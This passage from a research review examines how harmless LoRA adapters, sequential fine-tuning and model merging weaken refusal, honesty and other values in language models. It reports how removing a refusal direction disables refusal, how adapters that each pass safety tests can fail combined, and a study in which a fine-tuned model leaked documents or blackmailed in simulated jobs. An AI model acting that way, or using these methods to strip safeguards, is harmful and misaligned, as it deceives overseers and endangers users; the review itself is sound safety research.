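Springer and colleagues confirmed on two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity, but they did not measure how safety loss grows over time. They also scored how far each weight change extended into those directions. For full training, the score mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones, but for adapters it did not track harm clearly. They suggest this may be because of intruder dimensions, which are new leading directions that adapters add to a weight matrix. They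 state that all the fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, trained on dialogue summaries and school mathematics, left the harmfulness score at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the opposite pattern, with most of the damage occurring in the first ten steps and little afterwards. Damage could still have grown with the fourth power briefly within those ten steps.

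In a chain of adapters, the theorem applies at most to the first, because once that adapter has weakened refusal, the next one no longer starts from a model with ideal safe answers. If the fourth-power rule did hold, a company that tested its billing adapter after a short trial run would greatly underestimate the damage from the full run.

### The model may recognise harm but no longer refuse

Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that training on harmless tasks breaks the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They call this connection routing, a term unrelated to the routers that choose between adapters.

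One way to look for such recognition is the refusal direction. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and record its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers, at a chosen layer and token. They then subtract one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

How far a new prompt's activation h lies along r indicates how strongly the model treats the prompt as something to refuse. Researchers can remove this direction from the activation by replacing h with h − (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

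*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) disputed that one direction is enough to describe refusal, because it found several independent directions that also control it. The two results are compatible, since removing one direction may disable refusal even if others can influence it. But a company that monitored only one direction as it added adapters could miss damage along the others.

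Using a related method, Guo, Chen and colleagues converted each layer's activations into word scores with the model's own output layer, then compared the scores of refusal words and compliance words. After full training on 100 harmless examples, the scores of refusal words still rose in the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the model complied.

They then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance words, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the final activation determines the next word almost directly, so copying it would restore the gap wherever in the network the damage had occurred. A better reason to suspect the last layers is that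 refusal became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in part of the final layer, while science answers became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

Guo, Chen and colleagues also made damaged models begin their answers with "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one variant and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the knowledge behind refusal survives. But a similar opening made Llama-2 safe even without safety training, so the drop does not show that the effects of safety training remain.

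Even an undamaged model can continue a harmful answer while its activations carry a strong signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly the activations at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

If the routing explanation is right, the signal of harm should stay readable after a chain of many adapters, even as refusals become rarer. Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the mechanism only after full training of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so its role in adapters is an inference. They also expect a limit, since general knowledge declined too after training on 5,000 examples, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting.

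### Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Shallow alignment is about where in the answer refusal is decided, and routing is about where in the network. Gradient conflict may explain why some examples do more damage than others. The disagreements are about whether the effects of safety training survive and whether the damage comes early or accelerates.

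Training the damaged model and its pre-trained version on the same ten refusal examples would help distinguish routing from elasticity. If the damaged model learns to refuse much faster, something from its safety training has survived. If both need the same amount of training, elasticity becomes more plausible. This is a better test than looking for a signal of harm inside the damaged model. Guo, Chen and colleagues believe that models learn to recognise harm during pre-training, so such a signal could be present under either explanation.

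Researchers could test the timing by measuring safety loss at every training step of each adapter in a chain, with and without a gradual start. On a graph with logarithmic axes, fourth-power growth would appear as a straight line with a slope of 4. If alignment is shallow, safety loss should jump in the first few steps, and the jump should be smaller with a gradual start.

The explanations also differ on how easily a company could restore refusal and how long the repair would last. Routing and shallow alignment both imply that a few examples should be enough, because the model needs to relearn only when to refuse. Elasticity implies that repairs will be short-lived. Gradient conflict implies that they will last longer if later adapters are not trained on the conflicting examples. The curvature theorem does not cover how much training a repair would take, but it implies that the next harmless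 task could undo the repair.

Guo, Chen and colleagues restored refusal with a small number of safety examples. Ten brought harmful compliance down to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. They tested the repaired models on general knowledge and reading but not on over-refusal, so the models may also have refused many harmless requests. The repair may not last even if harmful compliance starts at 0%. A version of Llama-3.1 trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples also started at 0%, but after full training on 100 harmless examples it carried out 59.6% of harmful requests.

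## Do adapters forget less than full retraining, and does that last as they accumulate?

When a model learns a single task, an adapter usually damages its earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Over a series of tasks, this advantage can shrink or reverse, depending largely on how strongly each adapter changes the weights. Almost all the evidence concerns general abilities and earlier tasks, not refusal.

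### The case for adapters

The belief that adapters forget less than full fine-tuning comes mainly from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, for which Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics and code. The usual explanation is that the original weights stay frozen, but the adapters also learned less of the new material, which could explain the difference. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) answered this objection for RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model. They trained it on six separate tasks, with adapters and with full fine-tuning, until both reached about the same accuracy. Full fine-tuning still did more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

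A more recent experiment found a much larger gap between full fine-tuning and adapters over a sequence of tasks. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base, another small model, on four language tasks in a row and repeated this five times. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, while rank-8 adapters lost 0.6.

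The adapters had learned little that they could forget, however. Final accuracy averaged 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with adapters. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting gives averages straight after training on each task of about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for adapters. A model that always gave the most common answer on these four tests would score about the same as the adapters. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although adapters usually need a higher one.

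A longer chain of six tasks suggests the same problem. The adapters lost only 5.6 points on average, but about 36 or 37 points on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correct answer is yes for about 68% of the pairs, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would lose about 37 points. The experiment is good evidence that weakly trained adapters do little damage, but it provides little evidence about adapters that have learned their tasks well.

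Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, worked out mathematically when freezing the original weights should reduce forgetting. They studied a small two-layer network that learns one task by ordinary training and a second through an adapter. The adapter preserves more of the first task than full fine-tuning does if the network has not yet specialised, meaning that its units have not each lined up with a particular feature of that task. Once the network has specialised, the adapter reuses those units for the new task and forgets as much as full fine-tuning does.

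According to this theory, low rank does not make an adapter avoid the directions that matter for the first task. Marchetta and colleagues tested this in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. At every rank they tried, about half of the adapter's change fell on the half of the channels that mattered most for the first task, as would be expected by chance.

The theory is hard to apply to a released language model for two reasons. First, nobody knows whether safety training leaves such a model specialised in this sense. Second, in the theory, Marchetta and colleagues start A at zero and B at fixed values, the reverse of the usual LoRA method, because they argue that the usual start leads to catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary adapters may therefore forget more than the theory suggests, even before a network has specialised.

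### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared how adapters and full fine-tuning change a weight matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that gives its strength. They found that adapters often add new components, while full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the strongest existing ones.

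An intruder dimension is a leading direction of the updated matrix that resembles none of the original matrix's directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues measure resemblance by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They typically examine the ten leading directions and count one as an intruder if its cosine with every original direction is below a cutoff, such as 0.5.

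For example, take a 3×3 diagonal matrix W with diagonal entries 3, 2 and 1. These are also its singular values, and its singular directions are the coordinate axes. Adding the rank-1 update 6uuᵀ, where u = (1, 1, 1)/√3, adds 2 to every entry, so the rows become (5, 2, 2), (2, 4, 2) and (2, 2, 3). The singular values are now about 8.11, 2.52 and 1.37. The leading singular direction is about (0.67, 0.56, 0.48). These three numbers are its cosines with the original directions, so it is a mixture of all three and not close to any one of them.

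In three dimensions, the largest of these cosines is always at least 1/√3, or about 0.58, so no direction could count as an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a direction can differ much more from all the others.

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down after training. If the strongest intruder in a matrix has singular value σ, output direction p and input direction q, the new matrix is

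W + BA + (c − 1)σpqᵀ

Setting c to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In the example above, c = 0.7 would lower the leading singular value from 8.11 to 5.68 and leave the other two unchanged.

Forgetting here means the increase in the model's error when it predicts pre-training text. In RoBERTa trained to recognise duplicate questions, scaling down the intruders with c = 0.7 undid a third of the forgetting with no loss of accuracy on the task. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama-2-7B, c = 0.3 also undid a third, and accuracy fell by 0.1%, but a rank-16 mathematics adapter lost 15% of its accuracy at the same setting. When the researchers instead scaled down original components of similar strength in RoBERTa, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting.

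They then trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Adapters and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training went on, adapters of every rank lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. Each adapter added new intruders, while full fine-tuning added almost none. The researchers did not scale down the intruders in this sequence, so the claim that they caused the faster loss rests on the single-task experiments.

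### How strong can an adapter be before intruders appear?

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for the strength at which an adapter produces its first intruder in a given matrix:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's weight change, and γ is the constant that implementations multiply BA by. The critical strength θ̄ depends only on the original matrix. If s* is 1.5, the adapter would need to be 50% stronger to produce an intruder. If s* is below 1, the formula predicts that the adapted matrix already has one.

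For a square matrix with p singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σₚ, the critical strength is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a number slightly above the largest singular value. Every term in the sum is at least 1/z, so θ̄ cannot be greater than z. An adapter therefore never needs to be much stronger than the strongest original component to produce an intruder, and it needs less strength if many singular values lie close to the largest. The formula assumes that the adapter's leading direction is random relative to the original ones. In practice intruders appeared somewhat earlier than predicted, typically at 65% to 85% of the predicted strength.

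Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models. In each of 9,840 adapted matrices, they scaled the adapter to 25 strengths and recorded the threshold at which the first intruder appeared. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of the scans. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices would score 83%, although nobody could know that median before running the scans. The formula was better at identifying which matrices were at risk. Given one matrix with an intruder at normal strength and one without, it ranked the first as more at risk 89% of the time on average.

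Under the same training recipe with rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's matrices, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and 91% of Mistral-7B's. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the same data, the weight change spread over hundreds of directions, and its strongest component was less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The formula also gives a rule for limiting forgetting, which is to cap the adapter's strength in each layer at 70% of θ̄. In Mistral, the most fragile model, the rank-256 mathematics adapter raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.71 points. With the cap, perplexity rose by only 1.77 points, 62% less, and the model did at least as well at mathematics.

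Simpler methods worked about as well. Weakening the adapter by the same factor in every layer gave similar results, and halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from a weaker update overall, and the formula mainly helps a company predict which models need a weaker update. These tests used one adapter at a time. In a stack, the company would have to recalculate the thresholds after each adapter, because each one would change the matrix's singular values.

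### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments that compare the two methods over a chain differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Chain | Learning rate for adapters | Method that lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | BERT, 4 text tasks | Same as for full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| Marchetta and colleagues | ResNet-18, 6 image tasks | Best rate for each method | Full fine-tuning |
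| Shuttleworth and colleagues | RoBERTa, 6 text tasks | About 2 to 120 times higher, depending on rank | Adapters |

The number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, since the two six-task chains had opposite results. In the image chain, adapters lost 11.9 points on earlier tasks and full fine-tuning lost 15.9. Adapters also learned the new tasks less well, so final accuracy was about the same (75.2% and 74.5%).

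When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate for a single RoBERTa task, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting but similar accuracy. At the highest rates, one adapter caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. On Mistral, halving the rate reduced the share of matrices with intruder dimensions from 91% to 27%.

Learning rate may also explain a contradiction about rank. The dynamical theory predicts that forgetting grows with rank, but in the RoBERTa chain the lowest-rank adapters forgot the most. Shuttleworth and colleagues gave their rank-1 adapters 64 times the learning rate of their rank-64 adapters, so their results cannot separate the effect of rank from that of learning rate. A low rank does not protect a model if the learning rate is high. In a series of Mistral adapters, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 49% of matrices at the lowest rank,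 8, and in 91% at rank 256.

The experiments also measure different things. In the RoBERTa chain, the researchers retrained the final classification layer before each test, so the test shows whether the model still holds useful information about an earlier task. But a telephone company needs to know whether its agent still refuses an account thief without that retraining.

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks and measured how far its internal activations moved from their original values. On general mathematics text, they moved by 64% when a new adapter was merged after each task, and by 97% when one adapter was trained throughout. In both cases the drift kept growing as tasks accumulated. Wu did not test full fine-tuning. Drift on the earlier tasks' own inputs was a much better guide to which of those tasks the model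 forgot than drift on general text, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between drift on a task's own inputs and forgetting. If refusal behaves the same way, a company would have to measure drift on harmful requests, because stable results on general text would reveal little about refusal.

### Do intruder dimensions weaken refusal?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether intruder dimensions affect refusal, so any link is inferred from their effect on other abilities. Low rank alone doesn't protect refusal, as the chains of harmless adapters showed, but not every adapter weakens it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that, after LoRA training on tasks with checkable answers, only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers more often on average. Two 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they started, and a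 Qwen model, which was less safe to begin with, improved.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the strongest components of a weight change encode the behaviour that training added, and cites earlier work that found this pattern for safety training. If refusal depends on a few strong components, a stronger new one could outweigh them and weaken refusal.

The closest experiment is in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026). Across 24 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a score based on the singular values and directions of the weight changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. But the adapters that complied most had learned from data that rewarded harmful answers, so the score may not work for a billing adapter trained on harmless examples. The score also did not count intruder dimensions.

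There is also no fair comparison of how much each method reduces refusal, because Springer and colleagues' adapters may have learned less than their fully fine-tuned models.

A direct test would be to train a stack of harmless adapters, then measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests before and after scaling down the intruders. The control would be to scale down original components of similar strength instead. The test would also need a fully fine-tuned model that had learned the same tasks equally well. If scaling down the intruders restored refusal of harmful requests without changing how often the model refused harmless ones or how well it performed the new tasks, the intruders would be part of the cause.

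## What happens to refusal when separately trained adapters are combined?

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal in 120 merged models. A harmless mathematics adapter left refusal roughly intact on two of the three main base models and weakened it on the third. But each merged model contained only one added skill, so the results are indirect evidence about a telephone company that merges adapters for billing, scripting and Portuguese. The main reason for concern about merging several harmless adapters is still theoretical. Losses of refusal too small to notice separately can add up, and can also amplify each other.

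### How merging rules combine weight changes

Suppose the telephone company has trained its billing and scripting adapters separately. For three of the weights that both adapters change, the billing adapter's changes are (6, −1, 4) and the scripting adapter's are (2, 5, −3), in some small unit.

Weighted addition of the two task vectors gives a merged change of (8, 4, 1) at full strength (λ = 1) and (4, 2, 0.5) at half strength (λ = 0.5). The third weight changes little because the two adapters shift it in opposite directions.

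Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method that avoids this cancelling. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes and setting the rest to zero. Keeping two of the three gives (6, 0, 4) and (0, 5, −3).
2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding up the trimmed changes. The totals are (6, 5, 1), so all three signs are positive.
3. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the chosen sign. The result is (6, 5, 4).

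The scripting adapter's change to the third weight has disappeared. In practice, Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the largest 20% of changes. In their merges of 2 to 11 models, sign conflicts became more common as the number of models grew.

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. With p = 0.5, one random draw might turn the billing vector into (12, −2, 0) and the scripting vector into (0, 10, 0), which add up to (12, 8, 0). That is far from (8, 4, 1), but over thousands of weights the errors tend to average out. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% or even 99% of the changes from some models with little loss of skill, if the changes were small to begin with.

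All three rules use only the sizes and signs of the weight changes, not their effect on refusal. If refusal depended on the third weight staying near its original value, weighted addition would preserve refusal only by chance, and TIES would not preserve it.

The overall strength of a merge may matter more than the rule used to combine the adapters. When Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters into Llama-3.1, the model scored 71.2% on school mathematics with TIES, about the same as the unmerged model. It scored 62.2% with DARE, close to the 60.3% from plain addition at full strength. The formulas would predict this, since TIES averages the adapters' changes, while the expected result of DARE is their full sum.

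### Does routing limit interference?

Lee and colleagues argue that choosing adapters separately for each request makes interference less likely, because each adapter can change the model only in a few directions, adapters that respond weakly get little weight, and the mixture lasts for only one request. Another reason is that the router scales the weights to add up to 1, so the mixed output at any one matrix can't be larger than the largest single adapter's output there, whereas the sum of adapters added at full strength can be.

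As a check, Lee and colleagues compared the outputs of the adapters that the router had selected. In about 16% of pairs, the two outputs pointed in partly opposite directions. They concluded that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. The router mixes 20 adapters at a time, which form 190 pairs, so at that rate about 30 pairs would conflict in a typical mixture.

Adapters that weaken refusal in the same direction may be more dangerous than adapters that conflict, because their effects reinforce each other and this check would count them as compatible. The experiments also measured task performance rather than refusal, and they used pre-trained models, which normally have little safety training to lose.

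Routing also depends on finding the right adapter. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an adapter trained on medical questions lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 3.8% to 2.4%, while the matching adapter raised it to 14.6%. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) chooses adapters by the direction of their outputs and reports better results than other training-free routers on a 48-task benchmark. Better matching doesn't remove the safety problem, because the billing adapter is the correct match for an account thief's request that looks like a billing question.

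### Why adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model refuses a request whenever its refusal margin, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, is above zero. On the account thief's request, the released model has a margin of 2.0. The billing adapter alone lowers it by 1.2, to 0.8, and the scripting adapter alone lowers it by 1.1, to 0.9. The model still refuses with either adapter, but with both the margin is −0.3 and it complies.

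Each adapter would pass a test that records only whether the model refused, and the test would not show that the margin had shrunk. Merging both adapters at half strength would leave a margin of 0.85, but adding two more similar adapters, also at half strength, would bring it back to −0.3.

Testing every pair of adapters is not enough either. If three adapters each lower a margin of 2.0 by 0.9, any two together leave 0.2, but all three leave −0.7. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about merging in general. Its figures for how much safety behaviour survives a merge come from a simulator and pilot runs, so they don't establish how often this happens in practice.

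In the margin example the losses simply add. They can also amplify each other. Let L(θ) be the safety loss, which is higher when a model with weights θ is less likely to give safe answers. For two small task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, a second-order expansion gives

L(θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ L(θ + τ₁) + L(θ + τ₂) − L(θ) + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss at θ. The first three terms are what a company would predict from testing each adapter separately. The last one, the cross term, is the interaction that those tests miss. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) uses the same expansion, with a training loss in place of the safety loss, to explain why adding two adapters worked in a video model.

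Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights and its safety depends only on the first, so that H has diagonal entries 2 and 0. Assume the released model is at the minimum of the safety loss. If τ₁ = (1, 1) and τ₂ = (1, −1), each adapter alone raises the loss by 1. Together they change the weights by (2, 0), which raises the loss by 4: 2 from the separate increases and 2 from the cross term.

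The two changes in this example are at right angles, so an engineer who checked only the angle would expect no interaction. That check works if the loss is equally sensitive in every direction, which is the approximation in the video paper. The approximation suits refusal poorly, because Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity of safety-related answers. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes two fine-tuned models that failed to combine even though their weight changes did not oppose each other.

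The cross term can also be negative, meaning one adapter partly repairs the damage from the other. The term is proportional to the product of the two adapters' strengths, so halving both cuts it to a quarter. *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering* (2026) applies similar reasoning to adapters that a company merges one after another. In that setting, keeping each new weight change small during training lowers an upper limit on one part of the harm to earlier tasks.

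*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) describes running a model with two adapters at 49 combinations of strengths and measuring, for each prompt, how much their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers could use this method with harmful requests to test whether two adapters weaken refusal more together than tests of each one alone would suggest.

Ding (2026) reports in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters which each pass a safety test on their own can fail it when combined. Ma and colleagues class that work with research on deliberately malicious adapters, so it shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is among harmless adapters.

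### Refusal in 120 merged models

Ma and colleagues merged each of three safety-trained models separately with a harmless rank-16 mathematics adapter and, for contrast, with a public "uncensored" version of the same model, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They used four merging methods (task arithmetic, linear merging, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES) at five strengths, producing 120 models in total. They gave each model the 400 requests in HarmBench's standard set and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed it was harmful. On 100 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, this rule matched their labels 84% of the time.

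The table shows the harmful-compliance rate, in percent, for task arithmetic.

| Base model (rate before merging) | Added skill | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (19.5) | Mathematics | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (19.5) | Uncensored | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17.0) | Mathematics | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
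| Llama-3.1-8B (17.0) | Uncensored | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B (48.3) | Mathematics | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B (48.3) | Uncensored | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

On Mistral, the harmless mathematics skill reduced safety as much as the uncensored one, and slightly more at the middle strengths. On Qwen and Llama, the mathematics skill seemed to make the models safer.

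Ma and colleagues found that this improvement is largely a scoring artefact, mostly from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. HarmBench's official method counts an answer to these requests as harmful only if it reproduces the text almost word for word. The two judges had no such rule. In a smaller sample, they labelled 21% of the copyright answers harmful, while the official check flagged none. Copyright requests made up 13 of the 50 in that sample, so a change in how the judges scored them could noticeably lower the overall rate. The rates in the table don't separate copyright from other requests, so they could also hide a small loss of refusal on the others. The safest reading is that training on mathematics left refusal on fixed requests roughly unchanged in these two models.

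The choice of merging method hardly mattered on any of the three models. For Qwen and Llama, the four methods stayed within 3.5 percentage points of one another at every strength. This is only weak evidence that the choice wouldn't matter for a real stack, because with one added skill there are no conflicts between adapters to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes about its own merges that TIES has no signs to choose between when there is only one task vector. If linear merging means ordinary interpolation, it should give the same weights as task arithmetic in this case, yet their measured rates differ by up to 2.6 points, so much of the difference between methods may be noise.

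Adding a single adapter at full strength by task arithmetic also gives the same model as ordinary adapter training. The last column of the table therefore shows the effect of one adapter, as in the first step of the sequential experiments. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a clear loss at that step on an earlier Llama model, but they used different tasks and made three passes over the training examples rather than the one pass used here.

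Ma and colleagues conclude that only strongly safety-trained models tolerate merging with a harmless adapter. Some of their other results fit this poorly. The larger Qwen2.5-14B carried out 8% of the harmful requests before merging and 14% after a mathematics adapter was merged in at a strength of 0.6. An adapter trained on Alpaca's everyday instructions raised the smaller Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%. With 400 requests, neither rise is likely to be chance, though a code adapter's increase from 20% to 24% could be.

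They also looked for a warning sign in the weights. They estimated a safety subspace, a small set of weight directions thought to carry most safety behaviour, by subtracting an uncensored model's weights from the original model's and keeping the strongest directions of the difference. They then calculated the share of each task vector's squared size that lay inside this subspace. It was about 0.001 for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law, and 0.99 for the uncensored model. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the same type of model defined the subspace.

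An adapter with a low share can still be harmful, because the measure detects only one particular way of removing refusal. The Alpaca adapter had a share of only 0.034. Another uncensored model had a share of 0.001, the same as a genuine skill, but merging it into Qwen raised harmful compliance from 20% to 47%.

Results on fixed requests also did not predict how well a merged model resisted determined attackers. Ma and colleagues compared six base models with the mathematics skill added, and some that looked equally safe on fixed requests differed greatly under attack. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest harmful-compliance rate on fixed requests, 2%, but attackers succeeded more than half the time. They succeeded about as often before the merge, so the weakness came from the base model. A company that tests only its merged model could blame the adapter for a weakness in the base model, or miss it altogether.

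### Is merging safer than sequential training?

No published study seems to have compared refusal after merging with refusal after sequential training on the same set of harmless skills. The closest is *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which tests MagMax, a method that combines the two approaches. MagMax trains a model on tasks in sequence, calculates a task vector after each one, and keeps the largest change to each weight. The study used only two tasks, safety training and one new skill, to see whether MagMax protected the safety training, so it did not test how several new skills combine.

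In theory, the two approaches differ little when the weight changes are small. Suppose that each of two skills takes one training step of size η, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of their losses at the original weights. The total weight changes are

merging: −ηg₁ − ηg₂

sequential training: −ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁ (approximately)

where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second task's loss. The extra term appears because the second step starts from weights that the first step has already moved. If the tasks change places, it becomes η²H₁g₂, which is why order can matter in sequential training but not in a weighted sum. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) derives a related result for merging and joint training, in which a model learns all the tasks at once. Those two also differ only by terms of second order and higher.

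The extra term adapts the second skill to the first. It has no connection to refusal, so it could either increase or reduce the loss of refusal. Training a real adapter takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the difference may be large over that many steps.

Merging gives a company more control after training, because the company can weaken or remove a harmful adapter without leaving behind others that were trained on top of it. But every new combination of adapters and strengths is a different model to test, and weakening the adapters can also weaken the skills they add.

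Researchers could use Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three tasks to compare merging fairly with sequential training. They could train the code, German and science adapters separately on the same Llama and Mistral models, merge them, and repeat the tests of harmful and harmless requests. They would need to choose merging strengths that make the merged model about as good at the three tasks as the sequentially trained one. Otherwise, the merged model could seem safer only because it had learned less.

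## Do honesty, fairness and other values change too?

Refusal determines whether a model answers a harmful request. Its values show in how it answers and acts when it doesn't refuse: whether it tells the truth, flatters the user, treats groups of people equally, and takes care when using tools. Calling these tendencies values does not imply that a model cares about anything. Refusal and values can change separately. For example, the telephone company's agent could keep refusing to help account thieves but start agreeing with customers who misunderstand their bills.

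### Honesty can fall while refusal holds

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the chatbot answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on these conversations. They used adapters for the four open models, which have 8 to 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. A company might easily train such an adapter to make its agent friendlier.

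Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on a test of conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Yet they refused harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as before. A modest loss could go undetected on AdvBench, since it showed the smallest loss of any test set in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's chains on Llama, but a large one would probably have shown up.

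Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. The warm models' extra errors therefore came from the warm style and not from fine-tuning itself, which is moderately reassuring for a billing adapter trained on neutral prose.

Plain factual training can also harm honesty by teaching a model to answer every question, even those that have no answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, both with an adapter and with full fine-tuning. The trained model was much less likely to respond that a question had no answer. However, a simple classifier trained on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions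 still worked on the trained model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the limits of its knowledge but no longer expresses them, which is similar to the routing explanation for refusal.

In the same study, honesty also recovered substantially after only 60 updates on examples of saying "I don't know". This is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to decline more questions of every kind. In the full results, such retraining raised the main honesty score on questions with false assumptions from 56.5 to 68.6. But the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 points to 20.9. That gap widened clearly on only one of five tests.

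Harmless training can also improve honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Alpaca's everyday instructions as a control while training Qwen3-32B to be more honest, and the control itself led to high honesty scores. The result depends on the model's earlier behaviour, since a model that tends to hide information has room to become more honest when trained on ordinary conversation.

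### Tool use and bias

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B in simulated jobs where it could leak documents or blackmail someone to advance a goal. After training on ToolACE, a harmless tool-use dataset, it did so 7.3% of the time, detectably more often than the original model. After training on harmless examples the researchers generated, the rate was 15.5%. The same models never schemed in a separate set of tests, so the change was narrow. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that training on harmless-looking agent data made models less safe across several domains, but it measured refusal of harmful tasks more than values.

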